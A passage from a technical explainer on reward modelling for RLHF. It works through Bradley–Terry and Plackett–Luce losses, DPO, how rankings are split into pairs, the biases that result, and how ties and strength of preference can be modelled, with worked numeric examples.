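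The model assigned probability $p = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ to the choice the annotator made. The derivative of the loss is $-(1-p)$ with respect to the winner's score and $+(1-p)$ with respect to the loser's. Training lowers the loss, so each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by the same amount, and the push is stronger when the result was less expected. Its strength, $1-p$, is 0.5 if the scores were level, 0.12 if A beats C as predicted, and 0.88 if C beats A. Elo ratings change after a chess game by the same rule.

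In 100 comparisons between A and B, each of A's 73 wins pushes the scores apart by $1-p$, where $p$ is the modelled probability that A wins, and each of B's 27 wins pushes them together by $p$. The pushes balance when $73(1-p) = 27p$, which gives $p = 0.73$ and a gap near 1.

A careless click on an obvious pair therefore gives almost the strongest possible push on the scores. Christiano's team modelled people judging video clips as having a 10% chance of answering at random, which helps with this problem. It keeps the modelled probability of any choice above 5%, and the push from a wildly unexpected choice fades instead of growing.

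### What the comparisons leave open

If we add 100 to the score of every response to the moon prompt, the differences between those scores stay the same, so the probabilities and the loss do too. We could add a different constant for each prompt, and the scores would fit the comparisons equally well. So if a reward model gives the moon explanation a 3 and a poem written for another prompt a 1, the comparisons alone give us no reason to think the explanation is a better response to its prompt than the poem is to its own.

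An unknown constant in each prompt's scores is mostly harmless when training a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that two scoring functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same best policy, because a policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it has been given. The constant is more of a problem if a developer uses the scores to find the prompts on which a model does worst, or keeps only training examples that score above some threshold.

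The data also don't determine the unit of the scores. If we doubled every score and the spread of the noise, the probability of each choice would stay the same. The Bradley–Terry model sets the spread by convention, which is the only reason a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of winning. Scores therefore depend on how careful the annotators are. Suppose annotators who read carefully would choose A over C 88% of the time, but they skim half of the pairs and choose at random on those. A then wins only 69% of comparisons, and the fitted gap shrinks from 2 to 0.8, even though the responses haven't changed.

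*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that comparisons alone can't separate how much better a response is from how attentive annotators were. If annotators skim some pairs more than others, the fitted scores can even rank responses in the wrong order. The scale of the scores matters in policy training because developers weigh the score against a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty.

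When a response never loses, no finite score for it fits the data best. If A beat B in their only comparison, a gap of 5 between their scores makes that result 99.3% probable and a gap of 10 makes it 99.995% probable, so a bigger gap always fits better. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that finite best-fitting scores exist if and only if, however we divide the responses into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. A single annotator's ranking never meets this condition, because her top response has lost to none of the others. Statisticians usually keep scores finite by adding a penalty on large scores or a prior belief that scores are moderate, which has much the same effect.

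Developers normalise the scores to settle what the comparisons leave undetermined. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 over the task's prompts and the original language model's responses to them. This kept the scale consistent throughout training. When they collected new judgements during policy training, they refitted the reward model 19 times, each time starting from a random final layer. Without rescaling, the balance between score and penalty could have shifted with every refit. Ouyang and colleagues only added a constant to all scores, so that the example answers written by annotators averaged 0 and a positive score meant that a response scored above that average. Both teams made one adjustment for all prompts together, so neither made scores comparable across prompts.

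### Scoring responses nobody compared

So far each response has had its own score, as each player does in chess. This works when every competitor plays often. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average. In reward modelling, with two responses per prompt, $N$ responses typically get only $N/2$ comparisons, one for each pair, whereas estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. Each response's score would rest on a single win or loss. Separate scores would also be useless for training a policy, because it keeps producing new responses that have no score.

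The solution is to calculate the score from the text. Sports statisticians similarly predict a new team's strength from its players or budget. Suppose a response's score is $a$ times its accuracy plus $b$ times its simplicity, where each quality is either 0 or 1. In the moon example, A is accurate and simple, B is only accurate, and C is only simple. Since the annotator ranked A over B, $b$ must be positive. Since she ranked B over C, $a$ must be greater than $b$. We can now rank explanations of gravity, or any other topic, that no annotator has seen.

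A reward model scores responses using learned features that have no names. To build one, developers take a language model that has already learned to represent text and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the representation was a list of 1,280 numbers, and the score began as a weighted sum of them with random weights. Each comparison changes the network's parameters rather than two stored scores, so it also changes the scores of every other response with similar features.

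The network also learns the distances between scores by generalising across prompts. Most pairs are judged only once, so we can't measure a win rate such as 73 in 100 for them. But if responses with a certain flaw lose 88% of their comparisons across thousands of prompts, the network can learn that the flaw lowers a response's score by about 2 points. *ResponseRank* points out that standard RLHF depends entirely on this kind of generalisation to learn how strong a preference is.

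Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a suitable network's score differences converge on the true ones. They assume that true scores exist, that they vary smoothly with the features, and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. The estimates are least reliable for pairs in which one response is almost always preferred, because a small error in probability then produces a large error in the score difference. A 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and a 99.9% preference to a gap of 6.9.

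Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training groups. The drop is small, and both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing. But the test gives little evidence of how well the models score responses unlike any in their training data, which a policy may start to produce once it is trained to maximize the reward models' scores.

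### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues doubt that reward modelling needs the Bradley–Terry form. They argue that a reward model used to find the best response only has to put responses in the right order, so any increasing function of the true scores would do. The Bradley–Terry loss also trains the model to predict preference probabilities accurately, which is harder and may be unnecessary.

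Their alternative is to ignore the pairs, label every preferred response a winner and every rejected response a loser, and train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers one response at a time. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. They compared this method with the Bradley–Terry loss in over 12,000 runs, using six language models and the prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Existing reward models supplied the preference labels in place of human annotators, and 5% to 38% of those labels were wrong. To test each new reward model, the researchers had it pick the best of 500 responses.

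The classifiers generally did better, and held up better as the labels got noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human annotators disagree far more often than that. However, the simulated annotators shared one true scoring function and had a simple error rate, while people disagree partly about what counts as good, so the classifiers' advantage may not hold for human labels.

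The test also couldn't have shown a cost of getting the distances wrong. Picking the best of 500 responses depends only on which one comes top. Policy training is different, because it maximises an average score minus the penalty for drifting. Rafailov and colleagues use a known formula for the policy that does this best:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

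Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy gives only responses A, B and C, equally often, and $\beta = 1$. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the best policy gives A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. With scores of 4, 1 and 0, it gives A 94% of the time. Both sets of scores rank the responses in the same order, but they lead to quite different policies.

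The distances between scores also affect the speed of training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that policy training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. If a reward model gives gibberish −10 and every sensible response between 1.00 and 1.02, a policy that already writes sensibly gets almost no signal about how to improve, even if the ranking is perfect. They show that the minimum training time grows as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies it by ten. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that a reward model with a perfect ordering can be arbitrarily slower to learn from than one that orders almost every pair wrongly. Their experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters supported the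 finding that variance matters.

A scoring function that ranks responses correctly is enough to pick the best of a batch, but policy training also depends on the size of the differences between their scores. The Bradley–Terry model provides these differences, but their accuracy depends on its assumption about noise in the comparisons.

### Training the policy directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same likelihood without fitting a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the score that would make any given policy optimal: $r(x,y) = s(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Here $s(y)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which the policy is likelier than the starting policy to write $y$. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is very hard to calculate, but it is the same for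 every response to a prompt. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores, so the term cancels, leaving the loss $-\log \sigma(s(y_w) - s(y_l))$. Training on a comparison makes the policy more likely to write the preferred response $y_w$ relative to the rejected one $y_l$, and the effect is strongest when the policy's implied scores rank them in the wrong order. On sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as standard RLHF or better, and it was much simpler to run. DPO also has the problem of the undefeated response. If $y_w$ always beats $y_l$, the loss keeps falling as the policy's probability of writing $y_l$ goes to zero, however large the penalty $\beta$. Sun and colleagues credit Azar and colleagues with identifying this kind of overfitting in 2023.

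## How is a ranking of k responses turned into a training loss?

The Bradley–Terry loss compares one winner with one loser, but InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine responses at a time. A developer can train on such a ranking by keeping only the top response, splitting the ranking into pairs, or calculating the probability of the whole order. All three methods give the Bradley–Terry loss when there are two responses, but they can produce different scores from the same rankings when there are more.

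Suppose the moon-landing answers A, B and C still have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and an annotator ranks them in that order.

### Three formulas

Ziegler and colleagues asked only for the best of four responses, so they only needed a probability for that one choice. They used the softmax function,

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}},$$

where the sum covers every response on the screen. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice. (The paper prints the loss without its minus sign.) In the example, $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$ are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665 and the loss is 0.41. The order of B and C makes no difference.

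Ouyang and colleagues had full rankings, and they applied the Bradley–Terry loss to every pair:

$$-\frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The sum covers each pair in which the annotator ranked $i$ above $j$. Based on the scores, A has a 0.731 chance of beating B and a 0.881 chance of beating C, and B has a 0.731 chance of beating C, so the average loss is 0.25. This method, which statisticians call rank breaking, replaces a ranking with the pairwise comparisons it implies and treats them as independent.

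The third method uses the Plackett–Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with softmax probabilities. If the responses are numbered in the order she ranked them, the probability of her ranking is

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_{i+1}} + \dots + e^{r_k}}.$$

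For the order A, B, C, that is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, and the loss is 0.72.

The formula also holds if the annotator, instead of working from the top down, forms one noisy impression of each response, with the same Gumbel noise that leads to Bradley–Terry, and sorts the impressions. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give another equivalent description, a race in which each response finishes after an exponentially distributed waiting time. The mean waiting time is $e^{-r}$, or 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once A has finished, B and C have the same chances of finishing next as if their race had just begun.

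Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.471, which is close to 0.486 but isn't the probability of the ranking under any model of whole rankings. The products for all six possible orders add up to only 0.873:

| Order | Plackett–Luce | Product of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
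| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| All six orders | 1 | 0.873 |
| Circular results | 0 | 0.127 |

Cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, account for the missing 0.127. They can occur when the three pairs are judged independently, but not when the responses are sorted into one list.

The losses also push the scores in different ways. This table shows how hard the ranking A, B, C pushes each score up or down, before any averaging over pairs:

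| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response only | +0.33 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| All pairs | +0.39 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.33 | +0.02 | −0.36 |

The best-response loss lowers each loser's score by its probability of coming first, so it lowers B, the stronger loser, more than C. The all-pairs loss changes each response's score by the number of pairs it won minus the number predicted from the scores. A won 2 pairs and was predicted to win 1.61, so its score rises, while B won 1, as predicted, so its score doesn't change. The Plackett–Luce loss makes the same changes as the best-response loss, then also raises B and lowers C because B ranked above C.

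Ranking nine responses, like ranking two, doesn't place them on an absolute scale. Adding a constant to every score multiplies each numerator and denominator in the Plackett–Luce formula by the same factor, so the ranking's probability stays the same. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *Steered Not Stirred* that rankings constrain a reward only up to an additive constant.

### Luce's choice axiom and near-duplicates

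The best-response and Plackett–Luce formulas both depend on an assumption called Luce's choice axiom, published in 1959. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) describes it as the principle that the choice of one option over another doesn't depend on whether other options are present. More exactly, the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever the other options are. The softmax formula has this property because its denominator cancels when we divide A's probability by B's. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the odds are $e^{2-1}$, or about 2.7 to 1, with or without C.

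Near-duplicates violate the axiom. Suppose we add a response A′ that is identical to A except that "pictures" is changed to "photos". An annotator who prefers A to B 73% of the time will probably treat A and A′ as the same answer. She will rank both above B 73% of the time, order the two copies at random, and still put B first 27% of the time. With a score of 2 for each copy, however, the softmax formula predicts that B will come first only 16% of the time, because it counts A′ as a separate competitor. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem. Painting half of a city's red buses blue shouldn't change how many people drive, but the formula predicts that fewer will.

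The three losses respond to this annotator in three different ways. The true gap between A and B is 1. Given unlimited rankings of A, A′ and B:

- The best-response loss estimates a gap of 0.31, because A and A′ split the first places between them.
- The Plackett–Luce loss estimates 1.33. At a gap of 1 it expects B to land between the two copies 23% of the time. This never happens, so it widens the gap to make it less likely.
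- The all-pairs loss estimates exactly 1, because it uses only how often A beats B.

Real annotators won't be this extreme, but near-duplicates are common when all the responses come from one language model. So although the all-pairs loss crudely treats the pairs as independent, it is safer than that would suggest.

### Why shuffled pairs overfit

Ouyang and colleagues first tried shuffling the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, but a single pass through it made the reward model overfit, learning peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through the dataset, so the model is adjusted to the same response up to eight times in one pass. The researchers had found that the model tended to overfit after one pass, and repeating text within a pass had the same effect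 as making more passes.

Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single item in a training batch, so the network adjusts to the whole ranking at once. This also took much less computation, because the network reads each response only once. For a ranking of nine responses, it produces nine scores, and subtracting them in pairs gives all 36 differences. They report that accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a lot.

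Batching the pairs together keeps the network from training repeatedly on the same text, but it doesn't make the pairs independent, because they still come from one person's ordering.

Because the formula divides by the number of pairs, a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four, even though it contains more information. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, instead weighted each pair in proportion to $1/(k-1)$, so a ranking of nine counts 2.25 times as much as a ranking of four.

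### What does splitting a ranking cost?

For complete rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce model, the all-pairs loss gives the right scores even though the pairs in a ranking aren't independent. Han and Xu's explanation starts from the model's internal consistency, which means that if we look at two responses in a ranking and ignore the rest, one beats the other with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. In the table of six orders, A finishes above B in three, and their probabilities add up to 0.486 + 0.179 + 0.066 = 0.731, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B.

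Han and Xu also show that the all-pairs fit chooses scores that make each response's expected rank equal to the average rank annotators gave it. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give expected ranks of 1.39, 2 and 2.61. Dependence between the pairs affects how much the average ranks vary from sample to sample, but not the values they converge to as more rankings are collected.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the all-pairs loss, which splits each ranking into pairs, with the full Plackett–Luce likelihood. They assumed that annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the true score is a weighted sum of known features, as if developers trained only the final layer of a reward model. They proved that both methods converge on the true weights, with errors that shrink in proportion to one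 over the square root of the number of rankings. With enough data, the full likelihood gives estimates with lower variance, because maximum likelihood is at least as efficient in large samples as the wider family of estimators that includes the all-pairs method.

For limited data, however, their guarantees favor using all pairs, because the error bound for the full likelihood grows with $k^2$ and the bound for all pairs doesn't. Zhu and colleagues think this difference comes from a loose proof rather than a real weakness in the full likelihood, and their simulations support them. They drew three-dimensional features and weights at random, then generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. As the number of rankings grew, both methods converged and the full likelihood had the smaller error. Its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

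We can calculate the size of the advantage in the simple case where many annotators rank the same $k$ equally good responses. The number of rankings each method needs for a given accuracy is proportional to its large-sample variance, which has a simple formula. In these formulas, $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$.

| Method | Variance | $k = 4$ | $k = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | $(k-1)/(k-H_k)$ | 1.57 | 1.30 |
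| All pairs | $4(k+1)/(3k)$ | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| Non-overlapping pairs | $4(k-1)/k$ for even $k$, 4 for odd $k$ | 3 | 4 |
| Best response only | $k$ | 4 | 9 |

The all-pairs method needs about 6% more rankings than Plackett–Luce when $k$ is 4 and 14% more when $k$ is 9. Keeping only the best response requires 2.6 times as many sets of four as Plackett–Luce and nearly 7 times as many sets of nine, although an annotator can pick a winner faster than rank the whole set.

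Hajek and colleagues studied the non-overlapping pairs in the third row. If we split a ranking of four responses into two pairs with no response in common, the two results are independent under the Plackett–Luce model, so Bradley–Terry theory applies. The researchers proved that if each annotator gets a random set of items, this method, the all-pairs method and the full likelihood are all within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best possible accuracy.

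But a constant factor can still be large. One simulation split complete rankings of 1,024 items into smaller and smaller groups, using only the order within each group. When the groups had shrunk to pairs, the squared error was roughly four times as large if all the items were equally good, and six times as large if their scores ranged from −2 to 2. So discarding overlapping comparisons hurts accuracy much more than treating them as if they were independent.

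All these results assume that annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model. If some responses are near-duplicates, the full likelihood can give the wrong scores no matter how much data is used, while the all-pairs loss may still give the right ones. Accepting the extra 6% to 14% that the all-pairs loss requires seems reasonable for some protection against this error, at least until someone shows that annotators follow the model closely.

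### Which pairs can a developer leave out?

A developer might want to train on only some of the pairs in each ranking, such as the pairs of neighbouring responses, which are the hardest to tell apart. The ranking A, B, C would then become A over B and B over C. A over C follows from these two pairs, but leaving it out may still remove information useful for training.

Training only on neighbouring pairs gives the wrong scores, even with unlimited rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly. A and B are neighbours unless C falls between them. The order A, C, B has probability 0.179, and the order B, C, A has probability 0.029. Dropping the A–B comparison in these cases removes 24% of A's wins over B but only 11% of B's wins over A. In the comparisons that remain, the log-odds of A beating B are 0.83 instead of the true value of 1. Fitting one set of scores to all three kinds of neighbouring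 pair shrinks the gap between A's and B's scores further, to 0.76.

Other selections of pairs exaggerate the gaps. Each row below shows what the Bradley–Terry loss would learn from unlimited rankings of A, B and C:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A minus B | B minus C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The best with each of the others | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neighbours only | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.60 |
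| The best with the worst | 1.81 | 1.19 | 3.00 |
| The worst with each of the others | 1.52 | 1.05 | 2.58 |

Pairing the best response with the worst matters most in practice. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as how Bradley–Terry training handles a set with several losing responses. This pairing stretches the gap between A and C from 2 to 3, even though the annotator is surely most confident about that pair. C gets credit for beating A only if C comes first and A comes last, which happens much less often than C finishing ahead of A, so the loss counts too few upsets.

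Checking how well the model fits wouldn't reveal this error. In both of the last two rows, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log-odds of A over C, so the data look exactly like genuine Bradley–Terry comparisons with different scores. All the rows also put A, B and C in the right order, but a policy trained on the stretched scores would drift further from its starting point than the developer intended.

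*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) identified some general classes of selections that give the right scores and some that don't. Khetan and Oh state the resulting rule for full rankings. If a developer pairs the response in some position with any lower-ranked response, she must pair it with every lower-ranked response and give those pairs equal weight. Using all the pairs satisfies the rule, and so does pairing only the best response with each of the others. Using only neighbouring pairs breaks it, because the best response is paired with the second but not the third.

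Luce's axiom explains why pairing the best response with each of the others works. In these pairs, A beats B whenever A comes first overall, and B beats A whenever B comes first. The ratio of those probabilities is 0.665/0.245, which is $e^1$, as expected. The axiom doesn't guarantee the same ratio for last places. A comes last with probability 0.053 and B with probability 0.245, a ratio of 4.6 rather than 2.7, because the Plackett–Luce model doesn't treat choosing the worst response as the reverse of choosing the best.

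### Ties and incomplete rankings

Annotators don't always give a complete order, either because the form doesn't ask for one or because they rank several responses as tied. The obvious approach is to train on every pair whose order is known and leave out the rest, as Ouyang and colleagues did with ties.

This can leave the scores biased however much data a developer collects. If the annotator always groups the top two responses together and puts the third below them, the only known pairs are the third response with each of the top two. The last row of the table shows the result. Khetan and Oh find the safe pairs by looking for a separator, which is a response that every other response is known to be either better or worse than, with at least one worse. The developer can safely pair a separator with each response below it, but should leave out all other pairs.

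- **The best response only.** The winner is a separator, so its pairs with all the others are safe.
- **The top few in order.** An annotator might rank the best three of nine and stop. Each of the three is a separator. The full likelihood is also easy to use here, because the Plackett–Luce product simply ends after three factors.
- **The best and the worst of four.** The winner's three pairs are safe. The two middle responses are known to beat the worst one, but neither is a separator, so those two pairs bias the scores.
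- **The worst response only.** There is no separator, so no pair is safe.

A ranking of four responses with the middle two tied gives the same ordering as a best-and-worst choice, so only the same three of its five ordered pairs are safe.

Discarding known comparisons wastes information. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) keeps them by calculating the probability that one group of responses beats another. The probability that A and B both beat C is the probability of the order A, B, C plus that of the order B, A, C, which is 0.486 + 0.216 = 0.702. The negative logarithm of this probability can serve as the loss, and minimizing it leads to the right scores.

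The number of orders in the sum grows quickly with the size of the tied group. Two tied responses have 2 possible orders, and four have 24. If an annotator picks only the best and worst of nine, the seven in between have 5,040. Khetan and Oh therefore propose a range of methods between simple pairs and the full likelihood, so that someone with plenty of data can use a faster method that needs more of it. For a reward model, small ties shouldn't be a problem, since adding up a few dozen terms takes little compute compared with running a large network over the responses.

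These guarantees don't cover InstructGPT's rankings, because Khetan and Oh assume that the shape of the answer is fixed in advance, for instance when annotators are asked for the best two responses in no particular order. InstructGPT's annotators chose when to declare a tie, so a tie is evidence that two scores are close. Neither the safe pairs nor the group formula uses that evidence, and neither comes with a proof that it gives the right scores in this situation. Khetan and Oh leave the case for future research. The theory doesn't establish whether the bias in InstructGPT's reward model was small.

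### Tests on language models

In language models, the choice of loss also affects how much compute training takes and what the policy learns to avoid. Zou and colleagues compared the losses in direct preference optimisation, where the policy's own probabilities supply the scores. This method extends easily from pairs to rankings because the term that cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula also cancels from Plackett–Luce.

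Zou and colleagues' main objection to the Plackett–Luce loss concerns harmful responses. Suppose A is a safe answer, B gives some dangerous advice and C gives a lot. Ranking B above C is correct, but the loss then rewards the policy for preferring B to C, although the developer wants it to write neither. In the earlier calculation, the Plackett–Luce loss moves B's score up by 0.02, while the best-response loss moves it down by 0.24. They also object that the Plackett–Luce loss has to process every response in the set, so memory use grows with the number of responses.

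Hard preference sampling starts from the best-response loss that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 and changes how it treats the losing responses. It draws one losing response at each training step and favours those with high scores, since they are the hardest to tell from the winner. If B and C were equally common, it would draw B 73% of the time and C 27%. The scores come from the dataset or from an existing reward model, so the method needs more information than the ranking provides.

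Zou and colleagues prove that, with $m$ prompts and $n$ responses to each, their method's error is at most on the order of $n/\sqrt{m}$, compared with $n^2/\sqrt{m}$ for Plackett–Luce. This doesn't prove that their method learns faster, because both figures are upper bounds and Plackett–Luce's actual error may be far below its bound. Zhu and colleagues suspected that their own bound was loose in the same way.

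The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Hard preference sampling increased the average margin between the preferred response and its closest rival by 89% over direct preference optimisation and other methods. When the researchers tested the trained models on a separate safety dataset, the increase was 83%. Zou and colleagues read a wider margin as a sign that the model will produce fewer harmful responses. But their loss is designed to widen that margin, so the result mostly confirms that the training worked as intended. The models' average reward and the overlap of their answers with reference texts were about as good as with the other methods.

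## How are ties and strength of preference recorded, and do ratings do better than rankings?

Suppose an annotator compares two responses to each of two prompts. The first prompt asks for a thank-you note to a neighbour, and she picks the draft that is slightly warmer. The second asks whether to clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, and she picks the response that warns of poisonous gas over the one that gives mixing instructions. Both choices enter the dataset with the same label, "first response preferred", which doesn't record how much better the chosen response was.

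This matters when a developer has to trade one prompt off against the other. A policy is a single network, so training that improves its notes can make its safety advice worse. Suppose the two prompts are equally common and the developer is choosing between these policies:

| | Warmer note | Safe bleach answer | Preferred response overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Policy Y | 50% | 100% | 75% |

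X gives the preferred response more often, since it gives the dangerous answer 20% of the time while Y gives the cooler note 50% of the time. But Y has the higher average score if the score gap between the bleach answers is more than 2.5 times the gap between the notes, and we can't determine that from the two labels.

The size of the gap also matters for a single prompt. If the starting policy gives both bleach answers equally often and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 1, the best policy gives the worse answer 12% of the time with a gap of 2, and about 0.1% of the time with a gap of 7. A rate of 12% would be fine if the worse answer were a slightly cool note, but not if it were instructions that could gas someone.

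### Can choice frequencies fill the gap?

The usual reply is that strength of preference can be estimated from how often annotators agree when many of them judge similar pairs. If 60% prefer the warmer note, the gap between the Bradley–Terry scores is 0.4. If 999 in 1,000 prefer the safe bleach answer, the gap is 6.9, about 17 times as large.

Inferring strength of preference from choice frequencies works only if the noise model is right, and in particular if people choose more consistently when more is at stake. Choice frequencies most directly measure how easily people can tell which response is better. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer a note that spells the neighbour's name correctly, while only 70% notice a dangerous dose in a medical answer and choose the safer one. The fitted reward gaps are 4.6 and 0.85, so the reward model treats the misspelling as more than five times as bad as the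 dangerous dose.

Most pairs also get only one judgement, so the reward model has to learn the frequencies by generalising from similar pairs. If it is flexible enough to fit each ranking separately, it may not learn them. Suppose scores must lie between 0 and 1, each prompt has one ranking of three responses, and training uses the all-pairs loss. The loss is lowest when the top response scores 1 and the bottom one scores 0. If the middle response scores $x$, its two pairs contribute $-\log\sigma(1-x) - \log\sigma(x)$, which is lowest at $x = 1/2$. Every prompt therefore gets the scores 1, 1/2 and 0, so three nearly identical thank-you notes get the same spread of scores as two safe answers and a lethal one.

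This is called reward collapse, and it happens because the loss contains no information about the prompt except the order of its responses. One remedy is to replace $\log\sigma$ with a different function for each type of prompt, so that scores, for example, spread evenly for stories and cluster at the extremes for factual questions. But someone has to choose the function for each prompt, because the rankings don't show which one to use. Training for a single pass, as Ouyang and colleagues did, should also help, because the network has less chance to fit each ranking perfectly.

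A developer could instead compare responses across prompts, such as by asking whether the thank-you note answers its prompt better than the safety advice answers its own. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. But their labels came from an existing reward model, which can score any two responses on one scale. People may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts.

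### What does a tie mean?

Ties are the simplest way to record strength of preference, since a tie suggests that the gap between the two responses is small. In three datasets from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' responses, 30% to 40% of votes were ties.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether those draws mean that the two models are equally good. Rating systems such as Elo assume so, and move the models' ratings closer together after each draw. The researchers predicted the result of each vote in order, using the ratings from earlier votes. When they left the ratings unchanged after draws, predictions became 0.5% to 3% more accurate on average, depending on the rating system, even though they still had to predict draws. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes made no difference to accuracy.

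Draws depended more on the question than on how close the models' ratings were, which hardly mattered. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts and found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

This finding is about models, whereas reward models score individual responses, so it doesn't imply that reward models should ignore ties. If two models both answer that Paris is the capital of France, the tie is weak evidence about which model is better but strong evidence that the two responses deserve the same score.

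Some ties come from combining several people's judgements. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset with the same grades and averaging as HelpSteer3-Preference. The researchers gave annotators no tie option so that they would have to choose a response, but 22% of the averages still rounded to zero. Answers of −1, −1 and +1, for example, average to −0.33. The researchers left these pairs out of training as low-confidence. Such a tie may mean that no annotator had much of a preference, or that they preferred different responses.

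### Three ways to train on ties

The simplest way to handle ties is to drop them, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Llama 3's developers also dropped weaker preferences, using only pairs graded "better" or "significantly better" for direct preference optimisation.

Another option is to count a tie as half a win for each response, as Christiano and colleagues did. The loss is then $-\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_j - r_i)$, which is lowest when the scores are equal, so training on a tie moves the two scores closer together.

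These options can give very different gaps. Suppose 20 annotators prefer A, 10 prefer B and 70 call it a tie. Dropping the ties leaves odds of 2 to 1 and a gap of 0.69. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives A 55% of the vote and a gap of 0.20.

The third option is to model the probability of a tie. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed one such model in 1967, reasoning that judges can't perceive very small differences. The annotator perceives the gap $r_i - r_j$ plus noise, as in Bradley–Terry, but declares a tie if what she perceives is smaller than some threshold $\alpha$ in either direction. Response $i$ wins only if the perceived gap is above $\alpha$, so

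$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j - \alpha) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + \nu e^{r_j}}, \qquad \nu = e^{\alpha}.$$

The probability of a tie is whatever remains after subtracting both responses' chances of winning:

$$P(i \sim j) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,e^{r_i}e^{r_j}}{(e^{r_i} + \nu e^{r_j})(e^{r_j} + \nu e^{r_i})}.$$

Roger Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom in 1970. He required the odds of $i$ winning rather than $j$ to stay at $e^{r_i - r_j}$ even when ties are allowed, which the Rao–Kupper model doesn't do. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. This gives

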